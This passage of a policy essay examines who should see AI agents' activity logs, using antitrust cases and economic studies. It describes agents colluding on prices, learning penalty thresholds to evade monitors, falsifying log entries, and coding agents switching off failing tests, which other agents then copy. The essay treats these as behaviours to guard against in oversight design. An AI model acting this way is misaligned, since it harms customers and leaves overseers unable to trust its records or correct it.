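Agri Stats used to share its reports only with companies that supplied their own data, which excluded supermarkets, restaurants, farmers and workers. Under the settlement, it must offer most of its remaining reports to any buyer in the United States. It can't require these buyers to contribute data, and it can't charge them more than the average price small processors pay.

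The Justice Department regards the old arrangement as harmful in itself. A processor that knows what every competitor charges has an advantage over a supermarket that knows only what it pays itself. When it announced the settlement, the department called it a "significant red flag" when companies consider information too sensitive for the market but share it with their closest competitors.

Critics think wider access doesn't address the real problem. Raw Story's *'It's a gut punch'* quotes one who says the settlement legalises price-fixing as long as processors "bring the giant retailers and distributors in on the game". A large supermarket chain might use the reports to get a better price and keep the savings. The American Economic Liberties Project, in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, objects that Agri Stats can still send consultants to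 competing processors, with only a promise not to advise them on prices.

Evidence from other markets gives the critics some support. Courts have treated public availability as reassuring since 1921, but Danish concrete prices and petrol margins in Chile and Perth rose after the release of records that customers could also read.

A good argument against secrecy is that sellers keep the information they already have while customers get none. Agri Stats' staff seem to have understood this. When a restaurant group asked for the reports, an employee replied that the group's members might then quote Tyson's profits back to Tyson in a negotiation, and that this "would not be a good situation for us". Meat buyers are better placed than drivers to use such data, since they buy in bulk and negotiate individually.

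The Agri Stats settlement opens the reports on costs and production to buyers but bans the detailed price reports. Price reports from an Agri Stats subsidiary may continue because they are much less detailed and customers can already buy them. So even when customers can see a report, the settlement still limits how recent and detailed it can be. By contrast, the Australian settlement over Informed Sources let four competitors keep their live price data on condition that drivers got it too.

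A court can determine from documents whether customers can obtain a record. It is much harder to predict whether customers will use the record or how much sellers will learn from it, but the fuel and concrete studies suggest that these two factors matter more for prices. A public log of agents' actions would do well on the legal test but could still do badly on those two economic factors.

### Why tacit coordination is mostly legal

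In all the cases so far, somebody shared information with competitors, directly or through another company. A seller that reads a rival's public price and reacts to it has usually not shared information or agreed to anything. The US Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct is not an offence without an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

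European law is similar. In the *Wood Pulp* case, producers announced their prices for the next quarter in advance, often at identical levels. The Commission fined them, but the Court of Justice annulled most of its decision in 1993. Paper makers had wanted the announcements because pulp made up more than half of their costs. The Court held that parallel prices prove collusion only if nothing else plausibly explains them, and in this market the small number of sellers and well-known prices could explain them.

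This gap exists mainly because it is hard to say what the law should forbid. A kettle seller that matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival for undercutting a collusive price, but it may just as well be competing, and customers benefit from the lower price either way. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a company to set its prices as if its rivals didn't exist. Richard Posner disagreed in 1969 and wanted to treat tacit collusion as a kind of agreement. But as a judge in a 2015 case about text message prices, he accepted that it was legal.

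Turner's objection is somewhat weaker for AI agents. Nobody can order a sales manager to forget a rival's price, but an overseer can withhold the price from an agent or test how the agent responds to a forced price cut. Courts have not yet adopted this reasoning. If two companies separately tell their agents to maximise profit, and the agents learn from a public log that price cuts are unprofitable, there would generally be no agreement to punish under American or European law.

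The law does apply to some public statements. In 2006 Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, settled an FTC complaint that its chief executive had used a call with investors to propose higher prices to its only rival. An agent might prompt a similar complaint if it wrote in a public log that it would match any price cut but never start one. But the Valassis case was another settlement, and the FTC has also lost in court. In 1984 an appeals court overturned its order against makers of lead additives for petrol, whose practices included announcing price increases well in advance, because the FTC had shown neither an agreement nor a bad enough motive.

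Britain's competition regulator can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anybody broke the law. In 2014 the Competition Commission, which then had this power, concluded that the country's cement producers were coordinating. It ordered the largest to sell a plant, and it restricted the letters in which producers announced price increases to customers. It also required anyone publishing figures on cement production and sales to wait at least three months. Customers and the rest of the public had been able to see some of those figures, but the regulator judged that the producers were making better use of them.

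## Choosing who sees agents' logs, when and in what detail

### What current rules require

Most current rules on AI records send them to authorities, not to the public. The EU AI Act's main logging rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, says that a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it is working. For most systems, the rule doesn't list what the log must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual contents, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for doing or checking a task.

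The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rule's start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary retail pricing isn't on the list, so the rule doesn't require a kettle seller's pricing agent to keep a log.

Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Some problems take longer than that to find, as Anthropic's January intrusion and the coordination in Perth did.

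Authorities must send the provider a reasoned request to see the logs and must keep what they receive confidential (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). This procedure suits an investigation of one system better than a search across a whole market for prices that move together. The 2026 regulation gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data.

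California's SB 53 (reporting rules reproduced by Counsel Stack) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. New York's reporting rules take effect in January 2027. Both states exempt the reports from their freedom-of-information laws.

| Record | Who receives it | What others see |
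|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems (EU) | the companies involved, and authorities on request | nothing |
| Register of high-risk systems (EU) | everyone | most entries, but no record of the systems' actions |
| AI Office decisions (EU) | everyone | the companies' names, the main content and any penalty |
| Incident reports (California) | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | anonymous totals, sent yearly to the governor and legislature from 2027 |
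| Incident reports (New York) | an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | anonymous totals, sent yearly to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
| Large developers' safety frameworks (New York) | everyone | the text, with some redactions |

New York counts an incident as critical only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither price collusion nor a false tip to the police would qualify. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements.

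The EU also has a modest link between AI oversight and competition law, but it is very slow for agents that change prices every few minutes. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authorities supervising AI systems report to national competition authorities once a year.

### A shared log that competitors can't read

When agents from different companies deal with each other, each company's log usually covers only its own side. Reid and colleagues propose joining these logs. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions, a shared identity system would link every agent to a responsible company, and any later change would be detectable. A signature shows that the company vouches for its record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

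Reid and colleagues also point out that a company usually profits when its agent colludes, so they would require companies to share monitoring data with whoever runs the common system.

A shared log can help competitors collude if they maintain it themselves. Cong and He (2019), in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, model sellers who use a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly. The ledger can help competition because a new seller can offer a contract that pays out automatically if the seller fails to deliver, so customers can trust a business they don't know. But the sellers who check the entries also learn how much trade is taking place, so a seller with few customers can tell whether demand is weak or a rival has undercut it. This prevents the mistaken price wars in Green and Porter's model and makes collusion easier to sustain.

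Cong and He suggest separating the parties that keep the record from those that use it to trade. Their result is theoretical and doesn't show how much real ledgers have raised prices. The remedy is still sensible, because a seller can know that nobody has altered its rivals' entries without reading them.

Cryptography can make changes to a log detectable without revealing its entries. The record keeper publishes a short code calculated from each entry, and if anyone later alters the entry, the code no longer matches. If the entry is a price between $20.00 and $40.00, however, a rival could calculate the codes for all 2,001 possible prices and see which one matches. Attaching a long, secret random number to each entry before calculating the code prevents this. When a code appears could still reveal that an agent has just changed its price, so the record keeper would do better to publish the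 codes in daily batches.

### Restricting the log to overseers

If only overseers can read the log, they can compare all the agents' actions, while each agent sees only what it can observe for itself. Hiding individual orders in this way left Tran and Yu's traders unable to punish cheating reliably.

This restriction has little effect where prices are posted, because rivals can read them anyway. It matters much more where buyers and sellers negotiate privately, as in the Danish concrete market, because rivals there get only occasional hints of each other's prices, such as when they unexpectedly lose an order.

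An overseer with a private log could also protect agents that break a collusive pattern. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) in which a marketplace promises to top up the income of the first agent to cut its price, only if rivals retaliate by cutting theirs. A price war then can't hurt the agent that cut first, so its rivals have less reason to start one. In theory, every agent wants to cut first, prices fall, and the marketplace never has to pay.

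The marketplace would need precise timestamps to know which agent cut its price first. It would also have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, which is difficult even with a complete log. Agents might stage price wars to collect the money.

The main objection to overseer-only access is that it makes everyone else depend on the overseer. A marketplace is well placed to monitor its sellers' agents, but if it takes a percentage of each sale, it may earn more when prices are high. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who run the agents from those who monitor them, and adding independent outside reviews.

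### Delaying or averaging the data

Publishing a log late does little by itself to stop patient agents from punishing a deviation, and Cason and Khan's experiment with people suggests the same. Delay is better at giving a company time to fix a security weakness before attackers can read about it, and at making a bid less useful in current negotiations. Outsiders can still check later whether the overseer missed something.

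A delayed log can give agents information they couldn't get by watching the market. Suppose they can see that someone has paid a higher price, but not who. If a log with names is published three months later, they can match it to what they saw and identify the buyer.

Publishing only averages can permanently hide each agent's conduct from the others, provided that enough agents contribute. With two sellers, each can calculate the other's price from the average. If the average is $29.50 and one seller charged $30, the other must have charged $29. With twenty sellers, one agent's conduct is much harder to work out.

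Publishing only averages also hides from outsiders the kind of detail that Byrne and de Roos needed to trace BP's experiments in Perth. Agents could still collude using averages, since the graphite cartel did so using totals.

### Hiding names from other agents

An overseer can let agents see what happened but not who did it, as the FCC did when it hid bidders' identities in its 2008 auction. If agents don't know who broke the pattern, they can't single out that agent for punishment. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents random pseudonyms that change over time, so that they can't form stable partnerships.

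Agents may be able to recognise each other even if the logs use pseudonyms. Five independent yes-or-no facts are enough to tell 32 agents apart. An agent that buys only on Mondays, orders in dozens and always rounds its bids to the nearest dollar has revealed three, and it will keep those habits under a new pseudonym. Agents can also punish without knowing whom to blame by starting a price war against everyone, although this costs them more than punishing only the culprit.

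Hiding agents' names also makes honest dealing harder, as it did for the players who kept changing partners in Duffy and Ochs's experiment. Reid and colleagues want counterparties to be able to check an agent's reputation, which requires the agent to keep the same identity over time.

They describe a technique that could ease this conflict. With it, an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its bank balance. It might also prove, without giving its name, that no overseer has upheld a complaint against it in the past year. That would help a supplier decide whether to trust an unknown buyer, while revealing very little to rival buyers.

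Overseers need to know an agent's real identity and link it to both a company and a particular version of the agent. Otherwise, according to Idowu and colleagues, a developer could slightly change a sanctioned agent and release it as a new one.

### Giving customers the same data

When customers can see the same data as sellers, sellers are more tempted to cut prices. The German and Israeli studies suggest that this temptation can outweigh the help sellers get from the data if enough customers use it.

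Whoever runs the log can't reliably show it to customers while hiding it from sellers, because a seller can open a customer account or pay someone else to do so. The realistic choice is therefore to show it to both groups or to neither.

AI shopping agents could make equal access more effective, because drivers and shoppers often don't bother to look prices up. But they could also cause instability. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance or energy market in which many agents react to the same small price cut and switch to the cheaper seller at once. That seller raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest, and the cycle repeats. A short compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase would slow this down.

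### Publishing results instead of actions

An overseer could keep the log private and publish only results, such as how often customers complained about an agent or whether it passed a test. Outsiders could then compare agents without seeing each transaction. The AI Office will similarly publish its decisions but not the records it inspected.

Rivals can work out a seller's actions from some published results. If a seller reports 50 kettle sales and a profit of $500, a rival that knows each kettle costs the seller $20 can calculate that the price was $30. The laboratory experiments also leave it unclear whether publishing profits would keep sellers competing for long.

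An agent's results can look good even when it has broken a rule, so published results should come from an overseer with access to the full record. The public still has to trust the overseer's summary.

### Keeping the log out of the agents' inputs

A company can store a log without letting its agents read it. Withholding the log from them can matter a great deal after misconduct has started, because Cahyono's agents stopped colluding once they lost all memory of the collusion.

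Agents that read their own logs might also learn what triggers a penalty. Idowu and colleagues warn that this would help agents evade the monitor, and Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds for automatic shutdowns secret for the same reason. Agents also should not be able to write to the official log, because METR has found falsified entries.

The restriction makes agents less effective, because they need some memory of past events to do their jobs. It is also hard to enforce across companies. A seller that profits from high prices has little reason to stop its agent from reading useful data, and an agent that stores the prices it sees can build its own record.

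Publishing logs also makes it hard to keep them from agents. Any agent that can browse the web could read them, and developers might use them to train new models.

### Twenty purchasing agents

Suppose twenty manufacturers each have an AI agent that buys the same steel bracket from small suppliers. The agents send private bids, and each supplier sells to the highest bidder. Together, the suppliers make 2,000 brackets a day, and each bracket is worth $60 to any manufacturer. If the agents compete, the price is $50, and each agent buys 100 brackets a day, earning its company $1,000.

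Suppose instead that they have all settled on bidding $44. Each earns $1,600 a day, and the suppliers together lose $12,000. An agent that bids $45 could buy 150 brackets, the most it can use, and earn $2,250.

Twenty agents would find it hard to reach or keep this pattern by themselves. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were closer to the competitive level with five sellers than with three. But a detailed log could make a large group much easier to police.

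| Audience | Real-time public log | Regulator-only log | Monthly average, published six weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | every bid, with outsiders helping to search | every bid | the fall from $50 to $44 |
| Other purchasing agents | who bid $45, within seconds | only orders they lose | a small rise, with no name attached |
| Suppliers | what every buyer offers every supplier | the bids they receive | the usual price |
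| Journalists and researchers | every bid | nothing | the fall from $50 to $44 |

Punishment costs a large group much less when the public log shows which agent bid $45. A few agents can then outbid it at its regular suppliers while the rest keep paying $44. If the agents don't know who bid $45, they can punish it only by going back to $50, which costs each of them $600 a day.

Suppliers would benefit from the public log at first, because they could take their brackets to the buyer that pays $45. But they may have their own selling agents, which could use the same log to keep asking prices high and so harm the manufacturers.

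With the regulator-only log, an agent that loses an order can't be sure whether another agent bid more or the supplier ran out. The regulator can see twenty identical bids and apply Hartline and colleagues' regret test. Each agent could have earned $650 more a day by bidding $45, which is suspicious if it goes on for months. To calculate that gain, the regulator needs to know that a bracket is worth $60 to the manufacturer. That figure should appear only in the private log, since suppliers could use it to demand higher prices.

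The agents learn very little from the delayed average. One agent that bids $45 for 150 brackets raises the day's average from $44 to $44.075. If the daily average normally varies by about 30 cents because of differences in freight and finish, the average over a month of 25 buying days varies by about 6 cents. An agent that overbids every day raises that average by 7.5 cents, which is barely detectable. After four months the variation is down to 3 cents, and the other agents could be fairly confident that someone was overbidding, but they still wouldn't know which agent it was.

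The average is more useful to suppliers while the price is falling, because they can see that buyers everywhere have started paying less and can ask why. Once $44 is normal, the average makes a bad offer look fair.

In this market, it's probably best to give the regulator every bid and the public a delayed average. The regulator shouldn't have to rely on the average, because weak demand can lower prices just as coordination between the agents can. Suppliers who receive several identical bids also need a way to report them.

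### A team of coding agents

A software company that runs ten coding agents, by contrast, wants all of them to follow the rules and doesn't profit when they cheat. It can see everything they do but has too few people to read it all, so it may need the agents to check each other.

Suppose an agent switches off a failing test so its code will pass, and the company's staff check one change in 20. Suppose each agent that sees the change has a 50% chance of reporting it and a 30% chance of copying it. These invented figures illustrate how the number of observers matters.

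| Other agents that see the change | Chance that someone catches it | Expected number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 9 | almost 100% | 2.7 |

The first few observers greatly raise the chance of catching the cheat. Beyond that, extra observers mostly increase the number of agents that copy it. The table also assumes that agents decide independently. If they all run on the same model, they may all report the cheat or all ignore it, in which case adding observers leads to more copying without much more detection.

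The company should therefore show each change to two or three reviewers, instead of the whole team, before the system accepts it. Warnings worked best at that point in Vaid's study. If the reviewers find a cheat, the company should also remove the code from the shared record so that other agents can't copy it.

Reports should go privately to the company. Even then, an agent with only one reviewer can easily guess who reported it. Having three reviewers would leave it unsure, which is another reason to use more than one. Changing reviewers regularly would give agents less opportunity to retaliate or to get into the habit of approving each other's work.

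The purchasing agents can do their jobs without seeing each other's bids, but an agent reviewing another's code has to be able to read it. If the company hid all the agents' actions from each other, it would lose one of its best sources of information.

### The case for publishing everything

All the restricted designs rely on an overseer who reads the log, understands it and acts. The overseer may have too few staff, or may learn of a problem months late. Idowu and colleagues also describe "cognitive capture", in which regulators who work with an industry for years come to share its assumptions. Agencies rotate staff to reduce this risk.

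Secrecy makes these failures hard to notice. If New York's office receives an incident report and does nothing, the public may see only a yearly total that includes it. A full public log would let anyone find the incident and ask what the office did about it. It would also help people with no official oversight role, such as the economists who worked out how Perth's petrol stations coordinated.

The argument for publishing logs is strongest where agents can already see one another's actions. Publishing retail prices that every seller's software already reads helps customers and researchers a great deal while giving sellers little. The argument is much weaker for private bids like those of the purchasing agents, because publication would give rivals the names and prices they need to punish each other. Full logs may also contain customers' personal details and agents' spending limits, which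 no rival or stranger should see.

Outsiders can check an overseer even if the logs are not all published at once. Independent researchers could have access to the full log and the right to publish their findings without the overseer's approval. The economists who showed that margins rose after the Melbourne settlement used the petrol exchange's private records. Overseers could also be required to explain why they drop cases. The European Union regulation partly does this, since the AI Office must publish decisions to close a case because it found no grounds to act.

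A law could also require the overseer to release old logs automatically, with personal details removed. The codes published earlier would show whether anyone had altered the records since. The AI Office generally can't fine a company for an infringement that ended more than five years ago. If it released the logs after two years, outsiders would have up to three years to find infringements it had missed while it could still impose a fine.
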